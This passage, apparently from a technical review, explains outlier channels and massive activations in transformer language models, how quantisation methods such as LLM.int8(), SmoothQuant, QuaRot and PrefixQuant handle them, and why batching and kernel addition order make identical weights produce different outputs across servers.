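The baseline of 3 for kurtosis rests on the same point, that rotating the residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match gives an equivalent model. Under a rotation $R$, a matrix $W$ that reads a hidden state $h$ from the stream becomes $WR^\top$, and its output stays the same because $WR^\top Rh = Wh$. The length by which RMSNorm divides doesn't change either, so only the per-channel gains depend on the choice of coordinates. In most of these equivalent versions, no coordinate is special, because a random rotation would spread a value of 1,000 in one channel over all 4,096, at a magnitude of roughly 16 each. When a model's coordinates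 are special, researchers say it has a privileged basis.

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause of the outliers in their 200-million-parameter model. They first tested normalisation, because the standard version subtracts the mean and has a separate gain for each channel, and both depend on the choice of coordinates. When they replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all channels, the outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.

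They then considered whether floating-point rounding causes the outliers, since keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates might preserve precision. Randomly rotating the trained model barely changed its loss of about 3.02. They also trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and both learned as well as the original. The model whose layers all shared one rotation had a residual stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so no channels stood out there, but the outliers reappeared inside the layers after the rotation was undone. Only slight traces of outliers remained in the other model, where every read and write had its own rotation.

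The outliers had followed the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights. Adam, the optimiser used for most language models, makes updates that depend on those coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by a multiple of the gradient, so if the weights rotate, the update rotates with them. Adam divides each coordinate of its update by a running estimate of how large that coordinate's gradient has been. Suppose the first gradient is (1, 0). Adam takes a full step along the first axis and none along the second. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), and Adam takes a full step along both, so the move is 1.41 times longer.

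Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to quantise, later provided more direct evidence. It reports that excess kurtosis rose above 100 in models trained with Adam but stayed much lower in models trained with stochastic gradient descent. It also cites work in which making Adam less adaptive reduced the outliers.

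Adam can explain why large values line up with single coordinates, but not why a model would develop large values at all. The rotation experiments don't settle this either, because a kurtosis of 3 rules out a few dominant channels but not one very strong direction spread thinly over all channels.

Qiu and colleagues propose that the large values control the size of the other channels. All channels share RMSNorm's denominator, so raising one shrinks the normalized values of the rest. The learned gains seem to keep the raised channel from dominating the input to the next block. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, channel 304 was large at nearly every token, and its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most other gains stayed near 1.

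To test whether this rescaling matters, they capped the values in the residual stream while training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. With ordinary attention, training failed at caps of 100 or less. With gated attention, which had already removed most of the massive activations, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the final loss rose by only 0.003. Persistent channels appear useful but far from essential, and most of the instability came from capping massive activations.

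Outlier channels can also arise after the residual stream, in the normalised inputs to matrix multiplications, where *LLM.int8()* counted them. Raman and colleagues found that dividing by the length creates no new outlier channels, but multiplying by the gains does. A large gain can turn an ordinary channel into an outlier, and a small gain can suppress a channel that is large in the residual stream. When they replaced gains more than four standard deviations from the mean with the average gain in LLaMA-3.2-3B, perplexity rose from 7.83 to 11.42. Replacing the same number of random gains raised it only to 7.91.

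### Last-layer outliers and frequent words

The outlier channels in the last layer are mostly different from those in earlier layers and have a more specific function. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) had eight models predict the next token after 50,000 passages of 100 words each. They counted a channel as an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such channels.

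Macocco and colleagues set the 36 outlier channels in Pythia-12B to zero, which cut accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only those 36 channels, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Removing the same number of random channels changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model.

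The outlier channels affect the model's output through the final matrix, which turns the hidden state into logits. Common tokens tend to have large weights in these channels, so a large value there raises their logits. For the tokens whose logits they raise most, the 36 channels contribute about as much as the other 5,084 combined. When a rarer word fits the context better, the other channels can outweigh them.

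Five of the eight models follow this pattern. Of the other three, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lose less than half a point of accuracy without their outlier channels. Stable-12B loses 19 points, but its predictions become less varied rather than more varied.

### Removing massive activations from a trained model

Papers disagree about whether a trained model needs its massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting them to zero wrecks the model. Raman and colleagues report that eliminating the ones carried by residual connections, which are the great majority, has no measurable effect on accuracy. Both groups tested LLaMA2-13B, so it is possible to compare what they did:

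| Study | Where the values were changed | New value | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | Residual stream after layer 4 | Zero | 4.88 → 5,729 |
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | Residual stream after layer 4 | The massive activation's own average | 4.88 → 4.88 |
| Raman and colleagues | Output of the feed-forward block | Zero | 4.36 → 1,309,212 |
| Raman and colleagues | Output of the feed-forward block | Average of the whole tensor | 4.36 → 1,301,562 |
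| Raman and colleagues | Products inside the block, before $W_{\text{down}}$ | Zero | 4.36 → 4.37 |
| Raman and colleagues | Products inside the block, before $W_{\text{down}}$ | Average of the whole tensor | 4.36 → 4.36 |

Where the two groups intervened at similar points, they agree that deleting the spike, whether from the block's output or from the residual stream, destroys the model's performance. They also intervened with different averages. Sun, Chen and colleagues used the average of the massive activation itself, about −1,278 for the largest one, which leaves the spike in place, whereas Raman and colleagues used the average of the whole tensor, which removes it.

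The harmless result comes from changing a product one step earlier. Raman and colleagues' measurements from LLaMA-3.2-3B suggest that this shrinks the massive activation rather than removing it, although they reason that none can form in the output or travel along the residual stream once the product is gone. The two largest outputs were 328.25 and −303.25 before the change, and 24.125 and −22.375 after it. The ratio of their magnitudes hardly changed, from 1.082 to 1.078, so the intervention left a spike of the same shape at about 7% of its former size. RMSNorm ignores overall scale, so a smaller spike can have the same effect as long as it still dominates the vector. This would explain why the change does not harm the model, though nobody has tested it directly.

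The claim of "no measurable effect" is also too strong for some of the models. Setting the products to zero raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity on the C4 web-text dataset from 10.79 to 14.77, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 11.77 to 13.02. GPT-2, by contrast, tolerated even the removal of spikes from the block's output. An earlier comparison of Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B found that only the smaller model degraded badly without its massive activations. Trained models therefore vary in how much they depend on massive activations, but LLaMA2-13B clearly depends on them.

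### Training models without outliers

A model that collapses without its massive activations might not have needed them if it had been trained with a different design. Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key and value to attention as a built-in sink, and models trained this way did not develop massive activations.

Gated attention also works, but it leaves persistent channels. In the 2-billion-parameter models of Qiu and colleagues, it lowered the largest activation from about 6,000 to 2,800 and slightly improved the loss. They then added a small gate, called GatedNorm, after every RMSNorm so that the model could rescale its hidden state without a large channel. This lowered the largest activation to 430 and improved the loss again. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, GatedNorm raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, though nearly 40% of that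 gain came from a single mathematics test.

Results are less consistent for replacing normalisation altogether. DynamicTanh did not hurt performance in the experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues found that it raised the loss by 0.259, equivalent to about 30% higher perplexity, and that training diverged at all but the lowest learning rate they tried. The learning rates may explain much of this difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their models with and without DynamicTanh at 0.0003, whereas Qiu and colleagues compared a DynamicTanh model at 0.0005 with an RMSNorm model at 0.0043, a rate more than eight times higher. DynamicTanh may be harmless at low learning rates but still be a poor choice because it prevents training at higher ones.

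Some outlier-free designs have had drawbacks that became apparent only later. In *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, Liao and Monz (2024) examined a modified version of softmax, the function that makes attention weights sum to one. Models trained with it did worse in full precision when transferred to new tasks or given texts of a different length than those in training. It also didn't work well for models that predict the next token, and Liao and Monz revised it to fix that problem.

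Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that outliers come back even when a model has no obvious need for them. The residual stream serves as both the model's working memory and the source of its final answer. If outliers are a workaround for this double role, separating the two should make them disappear. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters that had one stream for working memory and another for the answer. Layers could erase and rewrite the working stream but could only add to the answer stream.

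The answer stream developed an outlier anyway. In the larger model, its biggest channel was 7.0 times the median channel, compared with 28.3 times in a standard transformer. That channel was 3.4 times larger at the first token than on average, and penalising additions to the answer stream raised this figure to 4.7. Vemula takes this as evidence that models need outliers for some function.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the answer stream may have inherited its outlier from the working stream, which had one in the same channel. The layers add a learned transformation of the working stream to the answer stream, and this transformation starts out as a plain copy. Attention also still read mainly from the working stream, where a sink was as useful as before. In the standard model used for comparison, the largest channel was no larger at the first token than at other tokens,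 so it was a persistent outlier channel rather than a massive activation. Vemula trained only one model per configuration, all of them far smaller than the models in which massive activations are most extreme.

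## Why outlier channels make quantisation difficult

The largest number usually determines how coarse the quantisation grid is, so one outlier reduces precision for every value that shares its grid. Quantising the weights alone saves memory, but to use a GPU's fast integer units, a backend also has to quantise the activations, where most of the outliers are. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8-bit weights and activations can halve memory use and nearly double the speed of matrix multiplication compared with fp16.

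### One outlier on an 8-bit grid

The most common method is symmetric quantisation. For 8 bits, it computes

$$s = \frac{\max|x|}{127}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,q$$

The scale $s$ is the distance between grid points, $q$ is an integer from −127 to 127, and $\hat{x}$ is the value the model uses. For example, four activations might be 60, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.8, where the first belongs to an outlier channel. A scale shared by all four would be 60/127, or about 0.472, while the last three alone would have a scale of 1.2/127, or about 0.0094.

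| Original | With one shared scale | Error | Last three alone | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | – | – |
| 1.2 | 1.417 | 0.217 | 1.200 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.472 | 0.172 | −0.302 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.945 | 0.145 | 0.803 | 0.003 |

With the shared scale, the small values become the integers 3, −1 and 2, and the rounding error on −0.3 is more than half its magnitude. Four-bit quantisation is far worse because the largest integer is 7, which puts the grid points 8.57 apart. Any value with magnitude below 4.29 rounds to zero, so the four numbers become 60, 0, 0 and 0.

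Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, use "deadzone" for the range of values that round to zero. They measured it at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$, the last matrix of the feed-forward block, where outliers are most extreme. At 4 bits, between 93% and 98% of the values fell into the deadzone, and they held 19% to 31% of the input's energy (the sum of its squared values).

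A quantiser can also use a smaller scale and clip whatever lies beyond the grid. This preserves the small values but distorts the large ones, which many models need. Chen, Tian and colleagues compared the two options in eight of the models from their survey of peak activations. In each model, they quantised the hidden states of the layer with the highest peak to 8 bits, with a single scale set using 128 text samples. They measured the error on 256 samples as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 dB the error has 1% of the signal's power, and at 10 dB it has 10%.

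Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has the lowest peak in the survey, scored 29.1 dB when the scale covered the largest value. Most models with medium or high peaks scored between 10 and 14 dB. With clipping at the 99.9th percentile, most of them fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 dB, so the error had more than 90% of the signal's power. The top 0.1% of values therefore held nearly all of the power, and the rest held less than a tenth. A score of 10 to 14 dB means the error had 4% to 10% of the signal's power, which is about what would result if the quantiser kept the largest values and erased almost everything else.

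Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also have low peaks but scored well below Qwen3.5-0.8B, so peak size was not the only factor. Chen, Tian and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check because it covers only one layer per model. The test also quantises the residual stream, whereas most 8-bit methods quantise the inputs to matrix multiplications, many of which RMSNorm has already rescaled.

The crest factor, which is the largest value divided by the root mean square, is a better guide to the error than the peak alone. Sathyanarayanan and Xu point out that when each token has its own scale, the power of the error relative to the signal grows with the square of the crest factor. A vector of 4,096 values drawn from a normal distribution has a crest factor of just under 4. In the five models they measured, the average crest factor of the inputs to matrix multiplications ranged from 7.5 to 47.2.

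### Which values share a scale

The damage depends on how many values share a scale with the outlier. An input of 2,048 tokens and 4,096 channels can be divided in several ways:

| One scale for each | Values sharing it | Harmed by an outlier channel | Harmed by a spike at one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 8.4 million | All other channels | All other values |
| Token | 4,096 | All other channels, at every token | Other channels at that token |
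| Channel | 2,048 | Nothing else | The same channel at other tokens |
| Block of 32 channels at one token | 32 | 31 neighbours, at every token | 31 neighbours at that token |

Giving each token its own scale does not help with an outlier channel, because every token has a large value in that channel. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Meta's OPT-66B on four language tasks. The model's average accuracy was 69.5% in fp16. With 8-bit quantisation, it was 33.1% with one scale per tensor, 32.9% with one per token and 69.4% with one per channel.

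That last result came from a simulation, because matrix-multiplication hardware can't easily use a separate activation scale for each channel. Suppose each token $t$ has a scale $a_t$ and each output channel $o$ of the weights has a scale $b_o$. The output is then

$$Y_{to} \approx a_t\, b_o \sum_c q_{tc}\, p_{co}$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the integer activations and weights. The hardware can add up all the integer products and apply the two scales once at the end. A scale $a_c$ for each input channel would have to stay inside the sum, since every product has a different one. Tensor cores get their speed from long uninterrupted runs of multiplications and additions, and Xiao and colleagues explain that a slower rescaling step in the middle would spoil this.

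Backends also differ in when they choose the scales. Dynamic quantisation computes them from each new input, while static quantisation fixes them in advance from sample texts, known as calibration data. Static quantisation is faster, but it clips any later value that is too large for the fixed scales.

### Keeping outlier channels in 16 bits

The method in *LLM.int8()* splits each matrix multiplication in two. Let $O$ be the set of channels with at least one value above 6 in magnitude. Then

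$$XW \approx \sum_{c\in O} X_c W_c \;+\; S\cdot\sum_{c\notin O} Q(X)_c\, Q(W)_c$$

The first sum uses 16-bit numbers. The second uses 8-bit integers, and $S$ applies the scales for each token and output channel. In the four-number example, 60 goes into the 16-bit part, so the other three values get the fine grid they would have without it.

Dettmers and colleagues tested this on their 13-billion-parameter model, whose perplexity was 12.45 in full precision. A single 8-bit scale per tensor raised it to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of the 6.7-billion-parameter model quantised the same way. Using a separate scale for each token and each output channel reduced the larger model's perplexity only to 16.48. Adding the 16-bit part restored it to 12.45.

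An asymmetric grid, which can be shifted away from zero, reached 13.47 without any 16-bit part. This fits the earlier finding that outlier channels mostly keep the same sign, because a symmetric grid then wastes much of its range on the side without outliers. The asymmetric grid no longer had an advantage once the outlier channels were in 16 bits.

A channel qualifies if it contains a single value above 6, so the rule covers both persistent outlier channels and massive activations. It works best when few channels qualify. Models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such channels, which added about 0.1% to memory use. But Xiao and colleagues report that about 30% of GLM-130B's activations are outliers, and processing that many in 16 bits would lose much of the saving.

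The other weakness is that the overhead could slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, although Dettmers and colleagues measured multiplications about twice as fast as fp16 at the size of a 175-billion-parameter model.

### Moving magnitude into the weights

SmoothQuant keeps everything in 8 bits. It divides each activation channel by a smoothing factor and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged:

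$$XW = \big(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\big), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the smoothing factor for channel $j$, not a quantisation scale. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the difficulty moves to the weights. At $\alpha = 1$, all activation channels have the same maximum and all the outliers move to the weights. Xiao and colleagues found that this greatly reduces accuracy. They used 0.5 for most models and 0.75 for GLM-130B.

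In the four-number example, suppose that the largest weight in every row is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Each factor is then the square root of the activation's magnitude, and the activations become 7.75, 1.10, −0.55 and 0.89. The largest magnitude is now 14 times the smallest, down from 200 times. The drawback is that the largest weights in the four rows, which were all 1, are now 7.75, 1.10, 0.55 and 0.89.

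Xiao and colleagues estimated the channel maxima from 512 sentences and built the smoothing factors into the preceding layer, so they add no work when the model runs. With smoothing, OPT-175B kept its accuracy even with one fixed scale per tensor.

4-bit weights have much less room for the extra magnitude. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared methods that use 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations on eight reasoning tasks. SmoothQuant did worse than plain rounding on four of the six models for which they report both. On LLaMA-3 8B, average accuracy was 69.6% before quantisation, 65.5% with plain rounding and 61.0% with SmoothQuant.

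Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2026), in *Trainable Smooth-Rotation Transforms with Learned Channel Scales for LLM Quantization*, trace part of the quantisation error to smoothing that shifts too much scale from the activations to the weights. They compute the smoothing factors from a high quantile of each channel instead of its maximum. With 4-bit weights and activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B, this lowered the error in selected layers by 11.1% compared with an earlier method that combines smoothing with rotation, and training the factors lowered it by 18.5%.

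Smoothing suits persistent outlier channels because one factor can fit a channel that is about equally large at every token. It works poorly for a massive activation, because a factor large enough to bring one spike into a normal range also shrinks the channel's ordinary values at all other tokens and enlarges weights that every token uses.

### Rotating the hidden state

A rotation spreads an outlier over all the channels instead of moving it into the weights. If $R$ is an orthogonal matrix, then $RR^\top$ is the identity, and

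$$(XR)(R^\top W) = X(RR^\top)W = XW$$

The model can therefore quantise $XR$ and $R^\top W$ in place of $X$ and $W$. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, use Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude and differ only in sign. For four channels the matrix is

$$H_4 = \frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

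It turns a lone spike, (60, 0, 0, 0), into (30, 30, 30, 30). The four activations from the example become 30.85, 28.85, 30.35 and 29.95. The next table shows the 8-bit errors after undoing each transformation. The errors for smoothing exclude any extra error in the weights.

| Treatment | Grid step | Error in 1.2 | Error in −0.3 | Error in 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared scale | 0.472 | 0.217 | 0.172 | 0.145 |
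| 60 kept in 16 bits | 0.009 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Smoothing | 0.061 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Rotation | 0.243 | 0.015 | 0.057 | 0.071 |

Rotation has a small effect in this example because there are only four channels. It divides a lone spike by the square root of the number of channels, so the spike shrinks by a factor of 2 here but would shrink by a factor of 64 with 4,096 channels.

Ashkboos and colleagues merge RMSNorm's gains into the next weight matrices, then merge the rotation into the matrices around the residual stream, so most of the rotation adds no computation when the model runs. Inside the feed-forward block, however, the entry-by-entry multiplication prevents this merging. The model has to rotate the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ each time it runs, using a fast algorithm that takes about $d\log_2 d$ operations for $d$ channels. Raman and colleagues suggest saving time by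 applying such transformations only where massive activations first arise.

With 4-bit weights, activations and attention cache, QuaRot raised Llama 2 70B's perplexity by at most 0.47 and kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks. At 6 and 8 bits, simple rounding after QuaRot's rotation caused no loss in Llama 2 models and needed no calibration data.

The choice of rotation strongly affects a quantised model's accuracy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues quantised LLaMA-2 7B to 4 bits after each of 100 random rotations. The rotated models were equivalent before quantisation, but afterwards the best was 13 points more accurate than the worst. Random Hadamard matrices did better on the whole, but their results still varied by up to 6 points. The researchers' method, SpinQuant, therefore trains the rotation on 800 text samples. With 4-bit weights, activations and cache, SpinQuant reached an average accuracy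 of 64.0%, compared with 66.9% for the unquantised model.

Spike tokens, the few tokens with massive activations, seem to explain why Hadamard rotations do better than random ones. *DFRot* (2024) reports that Hadamard rotations performed much better with 4-bit activations, but that the gap vanished when the spike tokens were kept in fp16.

Rotation can even make a spike token worse. In *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, Czakó and colleagues derive the largest value that remains at such a token:

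$$\max|\hat{t}| = \frac{\sum_{i\in O}|o_i|}{\sqrt{d}} + |\epsilon|$$

where the $o_i$ are the token's outliers and $\epsilon$ is an ordinary value. The input to $W_{\text{down}}$ in LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 channels, so a spike of 1,500 leaves about 14 in every one of them. In two layers with massive activations, the 4-bit error was higher after rotation than with no treatment.

The four-number example behaves the same way at 4 bits. Without rotation, the result is (60, 0, 0, 0). With rotation, all four values round to the top grid point, 30.85, and undoing the rotation gives (61.7, 0, 0, 0). The small values are lost in both cases, and rotation also introduces an error in the large one.

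Czakó and colleagues found that smoothing before rotating reduces the problem, because smoothing moves part of the spike into the weights, where the rotation spreads it out too. They tested this on a single 128-token sample from one model and measured the error only layer by layer.

Some models also have layers that QuaRot's code can't rotate in full, because it can build Hadamard matrices only for certain widths. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found such layers in 10 of 42 popular open models. The usual workaround is to rotate smaller groups of channels separately. In Qwen3-4B, one input has 9,728 channels, which are rotated in 19 groups of 512. Its crest factor stayed at 7.0, compared with 3.5 to 3.9 for inputs with a full rotation. A full-width matrix does exist for 9,728 channels, and using it cut the model's accuracy loss on trivia questions from 11.2 points to 6.0 with about the same overhead.

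### Confining spikes to a prefix

In *PrefixQuant*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the 4-bit quantisation error in the second layer of Llama-2-7B on a 2,048-token text and found that two spike tokens caused 94.7% of it. A backend can't simply reserve higher precision for these tokens in advance because their positions change from text to text, unlike those of outlier channels.

The method makes the positions of the spikes predictable by starting every input with a few tokens that usually spike. These are a full stop, a line break and the standard start token for Llama-2-7B, and only the start token for Llama-3-8B. The spikes then occur only in this prefix. The model computes the prefix's attention keys and values once, in full precision, and reuses them for every request.

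In the second layer of Llama-2-7B, the mean squared error was 54.63 with no treatment, 7.88 with a Hadamard rotation and 0.04 with the prefix added. The method still needs the rotation to deal with persistent outlier channels. Unlike smoothing and rotation, it isn't an exact identity, because even the unquantised model processes a few extra tokens.

The improvement from rotation alone conflicts with the finding by Czakó and colleagues that rotation increased the error in the same layer of the same model. The two groups measured the error at different points. Chen, Liu and colleagues also searched for the best clipping level, whereas Czakó and colleagues did not clip. Clipping could explain part of the conflict. In the four-number example, clipping that lowers the top grid point from 30.85 to 30 would restore the large value to exactly 60.

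On Llama-3-8B with 4-bit weights, activations and cache, PrefixQuant beat SpinQuant by 2.85 accuracy points even though it used fixed scales for whole tensors. Some of that gain may come from an extra round of fine-tuning. *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) had already searched for a prefix that minimises the error of later tokens. Chen, Liu and colleagues report that such searches can take 12 hours for Llama-3-8B, whereas PrefixQuant finds its prefix in seconds.

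### Four-bit block formats

Newer chips limit the effect of an outlier by giving each small block of channels its own scale. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *CodeQuant* that NVIDIA's Hopper and Ada chips compute with 8-bit floating-point numbers and that the Blackwell series adds 4-bit ones. The two best-known 4-bit block formats are MXFP4, with 32 values per block, and NVFP4, with 16. The hardware still has to apply the scales inside the sum of products, but only once per block instead of once per channel.

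If a 4,096-channel input has six outlier channels, each in a different block, they affect at most 90 other channels in NVFP4 and 186 in MXFP4. The values in those channels can still all round to zero, because both formats store values as 4-bit floating-point numbers whose smallest nonzero magnitude is a twelfth of the largest. In a block whose largest value is 60, any value with a magnitude below about 2.5 rounds to zero, including the other three values in the example.

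Block formats reduce the need for other remedies but do not remove it. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), a 4-bit method for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, applies SmoothQuant first because one large channel can set the scale of a whole block.

*HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with HIF4, a format for Huawei's Ascend chips that gives each group of 64 values a base scale and then refines it for smaller subgroups. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, normalisation and a learned gain of about 34 raise channel 51 of the attention keys from about 1.08 to roughly 155, which is enough to coarsen the grid for its whole group.

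Dong, Li and colleagues moved part of this magnitude from the keys to the queries, a step called smoothing, and made two other corrections to the attention computation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the quantised model then gave a different answer from the bf16 model on 8.2% of questions, down from 16.3%. Smoothing accounts for only part of this improvement. In three models whose keys had no concentrated outliers, the other two corrections alone removed 41% to 52% of the cases in which quantisation turned a right answer into a wrong one.

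### Where perplexity falls short

Developers usually tune and compare these methods by perplexity. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested how well perplexity serves this purpose for four models with 4-bit activations, most of them after a Hadamard rotation. They compared the rise in perplexity with the loss of accuracy on questions a model must answer from memory.

Perplexity ranked the quantisers well. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more accuracy. But the rise in perplexity understated the loss of accuracy. With the best-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on the questions fell by 10% to 23% of its original value.

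Most of the answers lost to quantisation were obscure. Of the questions that only one of the four models could answer before quantisation, that model could no longer answer 43% to 51% afterwards, compared with only 6% to 9% of the questions that all four could answer. Ordinary text consists mostly of common patterns, so perplexity gives little weight to rare facts.

Ranking quantised models by perplexity is also less reliable when outliers remain. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared a version of Qwen3-1.7B with rotated 4-bit activations to one with unrotated 6-bit activations. Their perplexities were close, at 14.19 and 14.98, but the rotated version lost 11.7 points on trivia questions and the unrotated version lost 23.0. Without rotation, much of the error comes from the deadzone, where small values are rounded to zero. After a full rotation, the error behaves more like random noise. The other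 three models showed no such gap, so the problem does not affect every model.

### What "8-bit" and "4-bit" leave open

Two services can offer the same model under the same label, such as "8-bit" or "4-bit", and still compute different functions, because the label gives only how many bits each quantised value uses. It doesn't specify which values share a scale, which texts are used to set the scales, how the service treats outliers or which layers stay in higher precision. In the four-number example, four 8-bit treatments turned 0.8 into 0.945, 0.803, 0.818 and 0.729.

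In tests by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations scored 58.9% with SmoothQuant and 65.7% with SpinQuant. Changing only the random seed for a rotation could shift a 4-bit model's accuracy by 13 points.

The name of a quantisation method doesn't fully specify how its scales are applied. *Faster Inference of LLMs using FP8 on the Intel Gaudi* (2025) describes a version of SmoothQuant for Intel's AI chips that fixes its scales from calibration data but allows either one weight scale per tensor or one per output channel.

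Some methods also make the result for one request depend on the other requests in its batch. If a backend computes one dynamic scale for a tensor that holds several requests, a spike in one request makes the rounding coarser for all of them. *LLM.int8()* has a similar dependence, because a single large value anywhere in the input causes its whole channel to be computed in 16-bit precision.

Two services can get similar test scores and still behave differently. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits. This changed the predicted class for only 3% to 6% of inputs in classification, but it changed the top search result for 33% to 46% of queries in retrieval. The top-scoring class or document is certain to stay first only if its lead over the runner-up is at least twice the largest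 error in any score. Search rankings rarely have such a lead, though classifiers usually do, so two servers that run the same model at different precisions can return different documents for the same query.

Outlier channels contribute indirectly to differences between quantised hosts, because they make plain rounding inadequate and each host chooses its own remedy. This doesn't explain why two hosts that both run the original bf16 weights produce different results, or why two INT8 kernels can produce different results from identical operands.

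## How the same weights give different hidden states

Two hosts can run the same unquantised weights on the same prompt, in the same number format, and compute different hidden states. They may add the same numbers in a different order, or round intermediate results at different points. Quantised kernels can produce different results even when their integer sums are identical, because they apply the scales in a different order. Each cause has a remedy, but the remedies slow computation by amounts ranging from about 1% to a factor of thirteen.

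### Run-to-run determinism and batch invariance

The computation that turns a prompt into logits usually contains no atomic adds, according to Thinking Machines. An atomic add is an instruction that lets each GPU core add its result to a shared total as it finishes. Because cores finish in an unpredictable order, the order of addition would change from run to run, and people often blame this for varying answers. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on GPU kernels written by AI agents, also describes atomic adds as uncommon in this computation. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got the same bits every time.

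A typical server therefore gives the same outputs whenever it processes the same requests in the same batches, a property called run-to-run determinism. But batches change with demand, and the result for one request can change with them. Thinking Machines multiplied a matrix with 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplied only the first row by the same matrix. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, and the discrepancy is the same every time. The example is extreme because each sum contains products as large as a million that mostly cancel.

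A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one input doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch. Most matrix-multiplication libraries lack this property, so a user's answer can change with the other requests the server is processing. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers shared the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

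*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a similar test that SGLang's developers ran on Qwen3-8B. Over 50 trials with randomly batched prompts, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while deterministic mode produced only one.

Run-to-run determinism and batch invariance both concern a single host, the first when it runs identical batches and the second when the batches differ. Two hosts can have both properties and still compute different hidden states, since each may use its own fixed order of addition.

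### How the batch changes the order of addition

Kernels that use split-K only for small batches add terms in an order that depends on the batch size. A batch-invariant kernel has to divide the sum the same way for every batch size. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on deterministic serving, points out that a kernel that always splits the sum performs extra additions in large batches, which already have enough rows to keep every core busy. A kernel that never splits the sum leaves cores idle in small batches.

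RMSNorm has the same problem, because a kernel may split its sum when there are fewer tokens than cores.

Attention is harder to fix because it also sums over earlier tokens. When a model generates text (decoding), each request usually adds one new token at a time, which leaves little work to do in parallel. Kernels therefore divide the earlier tokens among several cores and choose the number of splits that keeps the GPU busy. With 1,000 earlier tokens, each core handles 250 if there are four splits and 500 if there are two, so changing the number of splits changes the order of addition. *God Does Not Play Dice* gives an example of real code in which the batch size determines the number of splits. Thinking Machines' solution is to fix the size of the splits instead of their number, so that 1,000 tokens always form three splits of 256 and one of 232.

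The order of additions can also depend on how much of the text the server has already processed. Backends store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached tokens separately from new ones. With an empty cache, a text of 128 tokens takes four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are cached, they take three blocks, the last half full, and the 48 new tokens take two more. The same text now takes five blocks, with different partial sums.

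Long prompts cause a similar problem during prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt. SGLang handles prompts in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first chunk contains all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other, so the length of the first prompt determines where the server cuts the second. The deterministic mode described by LMSYS moves the cut back to a multiple of the attention split size, in this case 2,048.

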